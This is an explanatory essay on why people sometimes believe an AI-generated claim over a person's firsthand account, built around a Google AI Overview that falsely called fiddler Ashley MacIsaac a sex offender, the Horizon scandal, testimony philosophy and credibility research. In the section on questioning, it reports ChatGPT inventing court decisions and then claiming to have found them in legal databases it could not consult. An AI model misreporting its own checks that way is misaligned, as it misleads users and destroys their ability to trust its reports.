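# When People Trust an AI's Claim over a Person's Firsthand Testimony

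## An AI's claim and a person's own account

Many people now learn about events, objects and other people from AI-generated text, such as a ChatGPT answer or an AI Overview, the summary that Google often places above its list of links. A claim in such text sometimes contradicts someone who was there, or the person it is about. Both evidence and psychology bear on which account people believe and which they ought to believe. The choice matters most when someone acts on the AI's claim, as happened in Nova Scotia, Canada, in December 2025.

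The Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac planned for 19 December after its leaders read online that he had been convicted of internet luring and sexual assault. He had no convictions, and his record consisted of one absolute discharge, for possessing marijuana in 2001, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*. The false claim came from a Google AI Overview that mixed his biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025).

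The First Nation apologised on the day the concert should have taken place. Its executive director, Stuart Knockwood, wrote to MacIsaac that the cause was "mistaken identity caused by an AI error" and that he would be welcome to perform there in future. In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for $1.5 million. The National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports his claim that the false text included a sentence for sexual assault and internet luring and 20 years on a sex offender registry. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that he withdrew the suit before any ruling, in a notice of 29 July that gave no reason.

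### Whether the organisers heard him first

Whether the organisers trusted an AI's claim over MacIsaac's own account depends on whether he gave that account before they cancelled the concert, and the news reports leave that open. None of the reports cited here mentions MacIsaac denying the convictions, or the organisers asking him about them, before the cancellation. A December report carried by Global News said that the First Nation "had confronted him with the summary and had cancelled" the concert, which fits either order. A May report on the website of the radio station CKOM said that the First Nation confronted him and "then cancelled". That leaves room for a denial in between, but the report doesn't mention one.

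MacIsaac gave the most specific account to CTV News, and Townsend quotes it in *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*. He said the chief "messaged back" that the community couldn't have him because of his "past criminal convictions", and he wondered what they were talking about. If he remembers correctly, the accusation and the refusal arrived in the same message, so the organisers probably decided without hearing from him. The First Nation didn't respond to The Globe and Mail's request for comment. In its public apology, which appears in Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*, it blamed the decision on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" and described no conversation with him.

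A person's own account can be overridden or never sought. A listener who overrides it has heard the person, compared their account with the AI system's claim, and judged the AI system more credible. A listener who never asks may not consider the AI system more credible. They might have believed MacIsaac at once if they had asked him, and the AI summary did harm by making the question seem unnecessary.

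The leaders at Sipekne'katik apologised within days of refusing him, which is some evidence for this second reading. Godin writes that the First Nation apologised after determining that he hadn't committed the crimes, but doesn't say how it determined this. The National Post reports that, according to the lawsuit, community members saw the AI Overview and complained, and the leadership then cancelled. If so, two groups acted on the claim, and neither needed to speak to him first.

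Someone who is never asked for their account may also be unaware of the accusation, unlike someone who denies it and is disbelieved. A promoter who reads an AI summary and picks another fiddler has no reason to send an explanation. MacIsaac could only guess at the bookings he may have lost before December, and he speculated to reporters that the same misinformation had led to the cancellation of a concert in Mexico earlier that year.

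Even the cancellation is weaker evidence of belief than it seems. An organiser who saw a one in ten chance that the headline act had convictions for luring children might well call off the show, even while thinking the claim was probably false. The chief's message, as MacIsaac reports it, treats the convictions as fact, and MacIsaac said that locals "had believed the information". But his reputation may have contributed to the cancellation. A profane outburst at a Halifax concert in 1999 had already lost him many bookings, and a mistaken newspaper item or a rumour might have done the same harm in 2025. Only experiments can test whether people believe a claim more readily because it comes from a machine, since nobody can rerun the week with a human author in place of Google's system.

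### Four kinds of human source

MacIsaac's denial is firsthand testimony, a person's report of what they personally saw, did, experienced or work with. The term covers quite different ways of knowing something.

An eyewitness, such as a pedestrian who saw a car run a red light, has firsthand evidence, but they saw the event only once, usually briefly, and can't look again. They may have had a poor view, or may have since discussed it with others and absorbed some of their version.

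A person who works with the thing in question is better placed in this respect. Suppose a reader asks a librarian for a book that a chatbot has recommended, and the librarian can't find it. The librarian knows the catalogue from daily use and can search it again while the reader waits. But a missing entry shows only that this library doesn't list the book. To conclude that no such book exists, the librarian has to add expert judgement to what they saw firsthand, perhaps by trying other catalogues or noticing that the publisher never issued a series of that name.

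The person a claim is about may be speaking of public facts about themselves, as MacIsaac is when he denies having been convicted of sexual assault. He is very unlikely to have forgotten such a conviction, so the reason to doubt him is that a guilty man would also deny it. A listener who doubts him can look for court records. The next section discusses how much a bare denial should move a listener before anyone checks.

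Even when a person has good access to a public fact, the version that reaches the public can also be wrong, because the person gives inconsistent accounts or reporters garble them. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reports that MacIsaac said Google had apologised for the errors, but his lawsuit, as CKOM quotes it, states that Google "did not offer an apology".

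Finally, the person may be speaking about their own mind. People usually treat one another as authorities on their own thoughts, feelings, intentions and meanings, which philosophers call first-person authority. MacIsaac said that he felt "tangible fear" when he went on stage a few days after learning of the summary. No registry records that, and it would be strange to tell him he was mistaken. But this authority can give way, because people lie about their feelings and misjudge their own motives. A harder example is the public remarks he made earlier in his career that, according to The Globe and Mail, he later called sarcastic. He is the best authority on what he meant, but he also has an obvious reason to prefer the kinder reading, and a listener may fairly wonder whether he settled on it afterwards.

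An AI system's evidence also differs across these cases. For a street accident or a criminal record, it may draw on documents the person has never seen, and it could be right where the person is wrong. For a library's holdings, its information may be older than the librarian's. For what someone felt or meant, it has only what that person and others have written or said, which is outside evidence available to any stranger.

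### How an AI system comes to make a claim about a person

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the program processes enormous amounts of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the one that came next more probable. Anything the program later states about a person without looking it up comes from patterns learned this way.

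These patterns are often accurate for a name that occurs in thousands of articles. "Ashley MacIsaac", for example, is associated with "fiddler" and "Cape Breton". For a name that occurs in three articles, the patterns are sparse, and the model may complete the sentence with whatever usually follows names in similar sentences. This can produce a plausible but invented employer or date of birth. The patterns also don't record which documents they came from, so there is no entry for "MacIsaac, convictions" that an engineer could open and correct.

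Many systems add a second step, retrieval. When somebody types a query, a search program finds pages that appear relevant and places passages from them in the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages and its training. Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled After Google AI Overview* describes AI Overviews as text generated anew for each search from whatever Google can find that seems related to the subject. So there was never a single article about MacIsaac for an editor to check. The Globe and Mail reported that a search for his name alone had stopped returning an AI-generated biography, but a search that added a town connected to the other man had, for a time, still returned a summary with the words "convicted of sexual assault".

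Retrieval selects pages for relevance, but a relevant page may be about someone else. A search for one MacIsaac in Atlantic Canada can return a court report about another, because both the surname and the region match. News stories commonly give a full name once and then use only the surname, so a passage from the middle of a story may contain nothing to distinguish the two men. If the model then writes as though every passage is about the person in the query, it combines details about both men into one biography, even though each detail may be true of one of them.

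That is the most likely explanation for what happened to MacIsaac, but Google's public statement didn't explain the error. Its spokesperson, Wendy Manton, spoke only generally about features that "misinterpret web content or miss some context". Organisations can be mixed up in the same way. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a German case in which publishers complained that an AI Overview connected them to a warning notice about another company.

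A claim in an AI summary will normally be true only if the underlying page is accurate, the page is about the right person and the summary reproduces it faithfully. Suppose the chance of the first is 0.99, the chance of the second, given the first, is 0.6, and the chance of the third, given both, is 0.98. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.98, or about 0.58, and it is that low mainly because of the doubt about identity. Careful court reporting can raise the first number but not the second. MacIsaac could tell that the page was about someone else without knowing anything about the other man's trial, because he knew he hadn't been the defendant.

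### Why well-supported and unsupported claims read alike

The reader sees none of these steps. A model writes well-founded and unfounded sentences the same way, by choosing words that are probable given the preceding text, and that probability depends heavily on style. Biographies and news reports state criminal convictions flatly, so a model trained on them will tend to do the same. Developers can train a model to express doubt, and its internal probabilities give some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. But this approach is harder to apply to mistaken identity, because the conviction does appear in the retrieved text, perhaps in several reports, and a summary of that text looks well supported.

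Links to the underlying pages help less than one might expect, for the same reason. A reader who follows one may find an accurate report about a man called MacIsaac. Older search results would have listed that report separately, perhaps with a Newfoundland town in the headline, and the reader would have had to decide whether it was about the fiddler. The summary already attributes the report to the fiddler, with no sign that it could be about someone else. In an interview with The Globe and Mail, McMaster University researcher Clifton van der Linden described search engines as turning "from information navigators to narrators".

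Google puts a notice at the bottom of many AI Overviews that AI responses may include mistakes. Because the notice appears under both true and false summaries, it can lower a reader's trust in all of them, but it can't help anyone identify the false ones. MacIsaac complained to the National Post that small disclaimers "aren't what people see when you type in a name".

Human gossip usually comes with better clues to its reliability than a chatbot's claim does. A listener can ask a neighbour how they know a story about a musician, and if the neighbour says a cousin heard it somewhere, the listener learns that the source is weak. A chatbot will answer the same question, but it composes the answer by the same method as the original claim, and the explanation may not match what produced the claim.

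The National Post reported that by May 2026, AI Overviews for MacIsaac's name mentioned the errors that Google had since removed, and a search for the other man's offences returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. Google may have made some of these changes by hand. But much of the correction probably came, like the mistake, from web pages that the search program found, because newspapers had by then printed MacIsaac's denial many times.

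## How much a person's own account should count

The case for believing a person over an AI system's claim about them has three premises: the person usually has better access to the facts, they have to answer for what they say, and a listener can question them. Each premise holds often enough to matter but fails in fairly predictable cases, so a person's denial should settle some claims and barely change a listener's mind about others.

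### Better access, and its limits

Someone who took part in an event knows about it firsthand, while an AI system learns about it from text, and every step between the event and the text can introduce an error. MacIsaac, for example, did not need to look anything up to know that he had never been convicted of sexual assault.

Memory is the obvious weak point in a person's account, and it can fail even for their own opinions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which participants wrote essays against their own views, believing they had freely chosen to. Their views shifted towards the essays. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, while a control group remembered accurately. The questionnaire they had filled in earlier was a better guide to their past opinions than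 their memory was. Old messages or a diary could also be more accurate than a person's memory, and so could an AI system that had read them.

Nisbett and Wilson were mainly interested in whether people know why they do things. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare summarise their best-known demonstration, in which passers-by judged a row of garments. The experimenters randomised the order, yet people chose the right-most garment far more often than chance would predict. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that position had affected them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices using general ideas about what causes what, and are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. If so, a stranger could explain the choice about as well as the person who made it, and so could a chatbot trained on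 millions of people's explanations. The chatbot would probably make the same mistake, since few people write that they chose a garment because of its position.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies that this study tested whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding. The reply seems right, though limited. A shopper can be wrong about why she preferred the right-hand pair of stockings and still be right that she preferred it. By the same reasoning, a person's report of a feeling, such as "I wasn't angry", deserves more weight than their explanation of an action, such as "I left because I was tired".

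Even people's reports of their feelings sometimes don't match their behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson recount a study by Valins and Ray in which people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing a steady sound that they took for their own heartbeat. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but said they were just as frightened of snakes. They may have been less afraid without realising it, or equally afraid but behaving more bravely. Neither an outside observer nor an AI system could easily tell which. None of these experiments compared a person's account with a machine's claim, so they bear only on how good the person's evidence is.

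### Answering for what one says

On the assurance view of testimony, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a special reason to believe it. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* argues that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence even if left by accident, an assurance has to be intentional.

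Nickel explains in *Assurance views of testimony* that the responsibility requires the speaker to have adequate reasons for the claim and be willing to defend it when challenged. A listener can then pass a challenge back to the speaker. If Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries aren't in the library, and a third person doubts it, the friend doesn't have to search the stacks. She can say that Frost told her and leave Frost to justify the claim.

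Critics doubt that any of this makes the claim more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which an eavesdropper hears one friend tell another that the ice cream shop is open. Nobody has assured the eavesdropper of anything, but if she knows as much about the speaker as the friend does, her belief seems just as well founded.

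In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt criticizes Moran's comparison of assuring to promising. A careless promise still binds the person who made it, but a careless assurance gives nobody a good reason to believe what was said. Moran accepts that the quality of the reason depends on the speaker's sincerity and care, so the reason to believe seems to come mostly from those. Nickel's test case is the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, whose fraud came to light in 2011. Stapel had training, published work and a reputation to protect, and colleagues and doctoral students believed what he said about data he had faked.

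These objections don't rule out a more modest version. Speakers who expect to be challenged have a reason to check their claims first, and Nickel notes that this makes what they say more reliable. They can also adjust to what the listener needs. In one of his examples, Serena assures Henrik that some leftovers are safe to eat. If Henrik has recently had food poisoning, she can apply his stricter standard before assuring him. He couldn't count on that if he only read her mind and found that she believed the leftovers were safe.

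But having to answer for a claim can also give a person a motive to deny the truth. If a man would lose his job over a conviction, he has a reason to deny it whether he is innocent or guilty. This motive can greatly affect how much a denial is worth as evidence, as the worked example below shows.

### Whether questioning helps

A listener can ask a person for dates, places and names, then compare the answers with records. A listener can also question a chatbot, and Williams and Bayne (2024) note in *Chatting with Bots* that the better ones defend, explain and retract their claims to an impressive degree. But questioning is useful only if the answers depend on the facts. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) recalls two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT to confirm that the decisions existed, it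 claimed to have found them in legal databases, although it couldn't consult any.

Many chatbots can now search for an answer, so the person's advantage is smaller than it was in 2023. But a second search may find the same court report about a different man. The person can add facts that no web page contains, such as that he has never lived in the town where the trial took place.

Questioning can also be unfair to the person. An innocent man knows he has no conviction, but he may have no idea why an AI system's output lists one. If the listener expects him to explain the claim as well as deny it, his inability to explain it can look like guilt.

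### Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three reasons philosophers give for saying that machines can't testify. Machines lack intentions, nobody can judge them as rational and responsible, and people can rely on them but can't trust them. An article in The Conversation illustrates the difference between trust and reliance. A holidaymaker may rightly feel betrayed by a friend who carelessly lets her tulips die, but she can only be disappointed if an automatic sprinkler fails.

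For anyone who accepts the assurance view, responsibility is the deciding issue. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that an assertion is a commitment to defend a claim and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a toy and run, doesn't really mean it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't be responsible for what they do, and so can't be responsible for what they say. On their view, a machine's output gives no reason for belief unless a person accepts responsibility for it.

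In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think that some chatbots with suitable further training may meet the first requirement, but that none of them meets the second. Williams and Bayne explain that these chatbots can't be sanctioned because losing credibility isn't bad for them. Users can keep track of how credible a chatbot is, and training on human ratings can make it sensitive to their judgements, but it has no more to lose than a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints.

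Perhaps the company behind a chatbot is the real speaker. Nickel compared speaking machines to a girl whose father sends her to buy flour, where the girl speaks but the father makes the request. Williams and Bayne object that chatbots often have no equivalent of the father. Nobody at Google had to believe that MacIsaac was a sex offender before the AI Overview presented him as one. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-assertors", borderline cases that they compare to children still learning to assert things. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine produces without direct human involvement and that people experience as similar to a human's.

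Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion seems too strong. A thermometer asserts nothing, but a low reading is a good reason to take a coat. It would be just as good a reason if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt and nobody stood behind the thermometer. Testimonial reliabilists, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, hold that a belief gained from testimony is justified by the reliability of the processes that produced it. By that standard, a chatbot's answer can be a good reason for belief even if nobody takes responsibility for it.

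It is hard to know how reliable a given chatbot answer is. Magnus points out that accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and that the usual checks work badly. For instance, a good answer to one question is little evidence that the next will be good. Magnus found that ChatGPT explained a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well but was badly wrong about a related thesis whose name appears in only a handful of papers. Current models are much better than that 2023 one, but little has been written about most private individuals either.

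*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) also predicts that a model will keep general patterns in how people talk from the human testimony in its training text better than it keeps who said something, where it came from and what counted against it. A reader would need those details to notice that a report was about somebody else. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the related point that two identical texts can deserve different responses if different thought processes produced them, which also applies to two identical denials.

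### How far a denial should lower belief

Bayes' rule shows how much. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In odds form, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 0.5% of the musicians a festival might book have a conviction for a serious offence, so the odds that any one of them has a conviction are 1 to 199. (All the numbers here are invented.) An AI system reports a conviction for 90% of those who have one and 1% of those who don't, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 90. It raises the odds to 90 to 199, a probability of about 31%. Among 100,000 musicians, the system would correctly report 450 of the 500 with convictions and wrongly report 995 of the 99,500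 without, so most of its reports would be false despite its low false-positive rate.

The musician now says he has no conviction. Suppose that 80% of guilty people and 99% of innocent people would say the same. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.99, or 0.81, and belief in his guilt falls only to about 27%. The denial has little effect because most guilty people would make it too.

The listener's opinion of the speaker's honesty affects the first of those two figures, the chance of a false denial. If the musician is an old friend who would probably admit it, that chance might be 20% instead of 80%, and the listener's belief in the accusation falls to about 8%. This is why a stranger's denial gets less credit than a friend's.

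Suppose the AI system claims that the musician grew up in Halifax, and the listener again starts at 31%. The musician has no reason to lie about this. He would deny it 2% of the time if it were true, perhaps because he misheard the question, and 98% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.02, so his denial lowers the listener's belief to about 1%. The musician has excellent access to the facts in both cases, so nearly all the difference comes from the motive to lie.

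A detail the listener can check can offset that motive. Suppose the musician points out that the man in the court report has a different birth date, and the festival confirms it. If the musician really had a conviction, the AI system would rarely have relied on a report with the wrong birth date, say 1% of the time. If the AI system's claim is false, it usually comes from a mix-up between two people, so the dates would differ 95% of the time.

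| Evidence | Probability if he has a conviction | Probability if he doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.5% |
| AI system reports a conviction | 90% | 1% | 90 | 31% |
| He denies it | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 27% |
| The birth dates differ | 1% | 95% | 0.011 | 0.4% |

The birth date almost exactly cancels the effect of the AI report, so belief ends up about where it would be if there had been a denial and no report. Offering such a detail is some evidence of innocence even before anyone checks it, because a guilty man would take a risk by inventing one. But many innocent people couldn't offer one, because they don't know whose record the AI system has found.

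Multiplying the ratios for the report and the denial assumes that the two are independent given the truth. This means that among people with convictions, those whom the AI system reports are as likely to deny it as the rest, and the same holds among people without convictions. The assumption is probably close to true for a report and a denial, but it is often badly wrong for reports from two AI systems. A listener who asked a second chatbot, got the same answer and multiplied by 90 again would reach about 98%. But if both chatbots had relied on the same court report, the second answer would add almost no evidence. Magnus similarly warns that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one.

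The 1% rate of false reports is also an average, and the rate may vary widely between people. For a man who shares a surname and a region with a convicted offender, it might be 50%. The AI report would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the listener's belief in the claim would be below 1% before the man said anything. The festival may not know about the offender, but the musician may have been getting the offender's mail for years. If so, the most useful thing he can tell the festival is that the other man exists.

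### Testimonial injustice and the Horizon case

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a listener believes someone too little because of a prejudice, for example about their race, sex or class. The prejudice may concern their honesty, their competence or the evidence they could have had. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) describes a version by Sanford Goldberg in which the listener wrongs the speaker simply by giving their word less weight out of prejudice, even if the speaker suffers no harm.

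Preferring a machine's claim isn't necessarily a testimonial injustice. Suppose a listener gives the musician's denial the right weight but treats the AI report as having a likelihood ratio of 90, when for this man it is 1.8. The listener then puts the probability that the report is true at 27% instead of below 1%, entirely because of overrating the machine. One could reply that credibility is comparative, so giving too much to one side takes it from the other. But if every such error counted as a testimonial injustice, the idea would lose its connection with prejudice. The remedies also differ, since this listener needs a lower opinion of the machine rather than a better opinion of certain people.

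The description fits better when prejudice makes an AI system's claim seem plausible or is the reason nobody asks the person. Fricker, following Edward Craig, distinguishes an informant, whom one questions and holds to standards of honesty, from a source of information, such as a thermometer. Petruzella argues that people ordinarily treat chatbots as informants. A booking committee that questions a chatbot about a musician and never writes to him is treating the chatbot, rather than the musician, as its informant.

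The British Post Office scandal is a much larger case. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, for theft, false accounting and related charges because of faults in its Horizon accounting software, according to the University of Bath's *Mr Bates vs the Post Office depicts one of the UK's worst* (2024). Horizon involved no AI, but investigators and courts believed its figures over people with firsthand knowledge of their own conduct. The case can't show how far people would have believed the figures alone, because the Post Office backed them with its power to prosecute and withheld evidence of Horizon's unreliability from the courts.

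The sub-postmasters knew they hadn't taken the money, but they usually couldn't explain the shortfall on the screen because it came from software they couldn't inspect. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office held much of that evidence. In Bayesian terms, this presumption treats the chance of a false shortfall at an honest branch as close to zero. The likelihood ratio for the computer's figures then becomes so large that no denial can make much difference.

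Whether this was testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense depends on why the Post Office disbelieved the sub-postmasters. The disbelief may have begun with too much faith in the software, and racial or class prejudice may have made it worse for some of the accused. The prosecutions could also have created distrust of sub-postmasters as a group, since each conviction based on Horizon's figures would have looked like more proof that sub-postmasters stole and that Horizon caught them. Goldberg's "doctrine of contaminated evidence", which Petruzella also discusses, is a warning against this kind of circle, where a prejudice helps produce the evidence that seems to confirm it.

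The sub-postmasters' denials would have been much stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the accused were guilty if Horizon was sound and innocent if it was faulty, and that they denied the charges at the same 80% and 99% rates as before. One denial multiplies the odds that Horizon was sound by 0.81. Twenty denials from people who had never met would multiply those odds by about 0.014, making them stronger evidence than the musician's answer about Halifax. The real effect would be weaker, because some innocent sub-postmasters pleaded guilty in the hope of avoiding prison. For years, hardly anyone could combine the denials in this way. *From agnosis to accidental activism*, which draws on 28 interviews with victims, describes them as isolated at first, and most of those prosecuted didn't speak out. That began to change when Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster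 from north Wales, founded an alliance that brought them together.

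## Why a machine can seem more credible than a witness

The courts that believed Horizon's figures were following a legal presumption about computers. Someone reading an AI summary about a stranger isn't bound by that presumption, but may still believe the summary over the stranger. Psychologists have studied for decades why people believe some sources more than others, and much of what they found could apply to chatbots. None of the experiments below compares an AI system's claim with a firsthand account, so they can explain why a machine might seem credible but can't show that people would believe it over a witness.

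### How Hovland and Weiss measured source credibility

Source credibility is how believable a source seems, apart from how good its arguments are. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, isolated it by giving Yale students the same articles attributed to different sources. One article discussed whether an atomic-powered submarine could yet be built. Some students read that it was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The other three articles covered antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas, each with a trusted and a distrusted source. Every article had a version for and a version against, and each source was paired with both.

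Five days before the reading, the students had given their opinions and rated many sources in a survey that seemed unrelated. About 94% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy. After the reading, Hovland and Weiss counted how often students had moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted how often they had moved away. The net shift was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The study had only 61 students, and the results varied a lot by topic. On submarines, the net shift was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda, while on cinemas it was slightly larger for a film-gossip columnist than for Fortune magazine.

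The students remembered the facts equally well whichever source they saw, answering 84% of quiz questions correctly for trusted sources and 82% for distrusted ones. So they had learned what "Pravda" said but had not accepted it. Four weeks later that resistance had largely gone. Agreement had fallen by a net 12% or so for the trusted sources and risen by about 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that people remember a claim but stop connecting it with its source, a pattern known as the sleeper effect. If it extends to chatbots, someone who rightly discounts an AI summary today might half believe it next month, when they remember only something about a fiddler and an assault.

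Hovland and Weiss also noted that, without a neutral source for comparison, they couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made people believe a claim more or Pravda's made them believe it less, though they leaned towards the latter. Similarly, when people believe a machine over a person, it may be because they think highly of the machine or because they distrust the person.

### Expertise, trustworthiness and the accused person's problem

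A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes a credible source as one that is both expert and trustworthy. An expert source is in a position to know the truth, and a trustworthy one honestly reports what it knows. Hovland and Weiss mixed the two qualities in their choice of sources. A gossip columnist may be honest but know little about the cinema business, while Pravda's writers might have known a good deal about submarines but had reasons to mislead. Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of such research found that more credible sources are usually more persuasive, but that the effect depends on the message and the audience.

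A chatbot can seem expert because it answers questions about almost anything. Someone it has just helped with a tax form and a cholesterol test may expect equally good answers about a local librarian, even though the web has far less information about the librarian than about taxes or cholesterol. Fluent, detailed prose adds to the impression of expertise. A witness who can describe a car in detail probably saw it, but a chatbot's details are weaker evidence because it may have invented them.

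A chatbot may also seem trustworthy because it has no evident motive to lie. It gains nothing if MacIsaac is guilty, and a reader can be fairly sure that it has no grudge against him. But it can still mistake one man for another.

The person concerned, by contrast, has the best access to the facts and an obvious interest in how the dispute ends. People do seem to take such interests into account. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams reported that a convicted criminal persuaded people poorly when he argued for weaker courts but well when he argued, against his own interest, for stronger ones. A falsely accused man can't gain credibility this way about the accusation itself, because the only statement against his interest would be a false confession. At best he can admit something smaller, as MacIsaac could with his discharge for possessing marijuana.

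There is less evidence than one might expect that people see AI systems as impartial. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" and ChatGPT as sources of the same health advice. In one scenario, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, some participants read advice with a conservative or liberal slant. The researchers expected people to see the AI sources as less biased than the nurse, but *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the data didn't support this. However, a nurse has no personal stake in whether a stranger freezes her eggs, and people may see AI as more impartial only when the human has something to lose.

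### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, uses the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of judging a machine by what people think machines are typically like. In its positive form, people assume a machine is objective and accurate. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, defines the negative form as seeing machines as mechanistic, incapable of subjective judgement and unable to detect emotions.

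*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which Sundar, Mengqi Liao and colleagues showed 291 people in the United States simulated social media posts, some labelled as fact-checked by AI and others by humans. Participants trusted the two about equally. They assumed that the AI was objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and Liao suggests that these views cancelled out. That could explain why studies that only ask whether people prefer AI or humans get different answers. Which view is stronger might depend on the task.

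Participants in the fact-checking study thought AI was good at spotting suspicious wording and humans were better at piecing together evidence from several sources. By that standard they should be wary of an AI biography, which has to combine evidence from several pages. But a reader may assume that a machine just looks up whether a man has a criminal conviction, in which case the positive heuristic would probably apply. Deciding whether he was being sarcastic in an old interview seems more like a matter of human judgement. If so, MacIsaac would find it harder to be believed when he denied a conviction than when he explained what he had meant. This is only a prediction, because the study didn't test claims about people against their own accounts.

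### A friendly assistant that gives false answers

A conversational style could make a chatbot seem less like a machine and so weaken the negative heuristic. Liao and Sundar tested this in an online experiment with 477 American adults, published in 2026. They told participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The chat actually followed a script containing false health claims, according to a Russian newspaper's account of the study (Век, 2026, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*). One was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

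Some participants met a chatty version of the assistant. It greeted them, made small talk, referred back to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. The others got a plain version. The researchers also varied whether people could verify the answers, which made eight groups in all:

| Verification condition | What participants could do |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
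| Cue only | See a sign that information might need checking, but not check it |
| Forced | Press a button to check before going on |
| Voluntary | Press the button or skip it |

Participants trusted the chatty version of the assistant more, even though its information was false. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker negative heuristic, meaning that the assistant seemed less cold and mechanical. The chatty style didn't make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective. People can apparently find a false claim more credible without thinking its source is better informed.

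The explanation is less certain than the effect. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, Liao and Sundar credited a different shortcut, social presence, which is roughly the feeling of dealing with somebody rather than something. The two ideas are close, and both could be right. But the researchers randomly assigned only the style and measured people's impressions of the assistant afterwards, so it's hard to establish which impression produced the trust.

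The cue alone barely changed trust. People who checked the information found it much less credible, but only 61 of the 122 who were free to choose did so. Those 61 may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the forced condition is useful because it made everyone check. Every claim participants could check was false, so the experiment can't show whether checking would have lowered or raised trust in true answers.

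A tool of this kind might not have helped MacIsaac. It is supposed to check whether evidence supports an answer, but a search for evidence that a MacIsaac was convicted could have found a real court report about the other man. A user who checked might then have trusted the false claim more.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that users may like personable AI more but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. Perhaps warmth makes a source seem more pleasant and believable but makes people less likely to follow its orders. If warmth does raise trust, that is a concern because training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researcher Franziska Sofia Hafner explains why friendly chatbots make more mistakes*.

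### Describing a chatbot as a companion or a machine

People also form expectations of chatbots from what others say about them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 people in the United States either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

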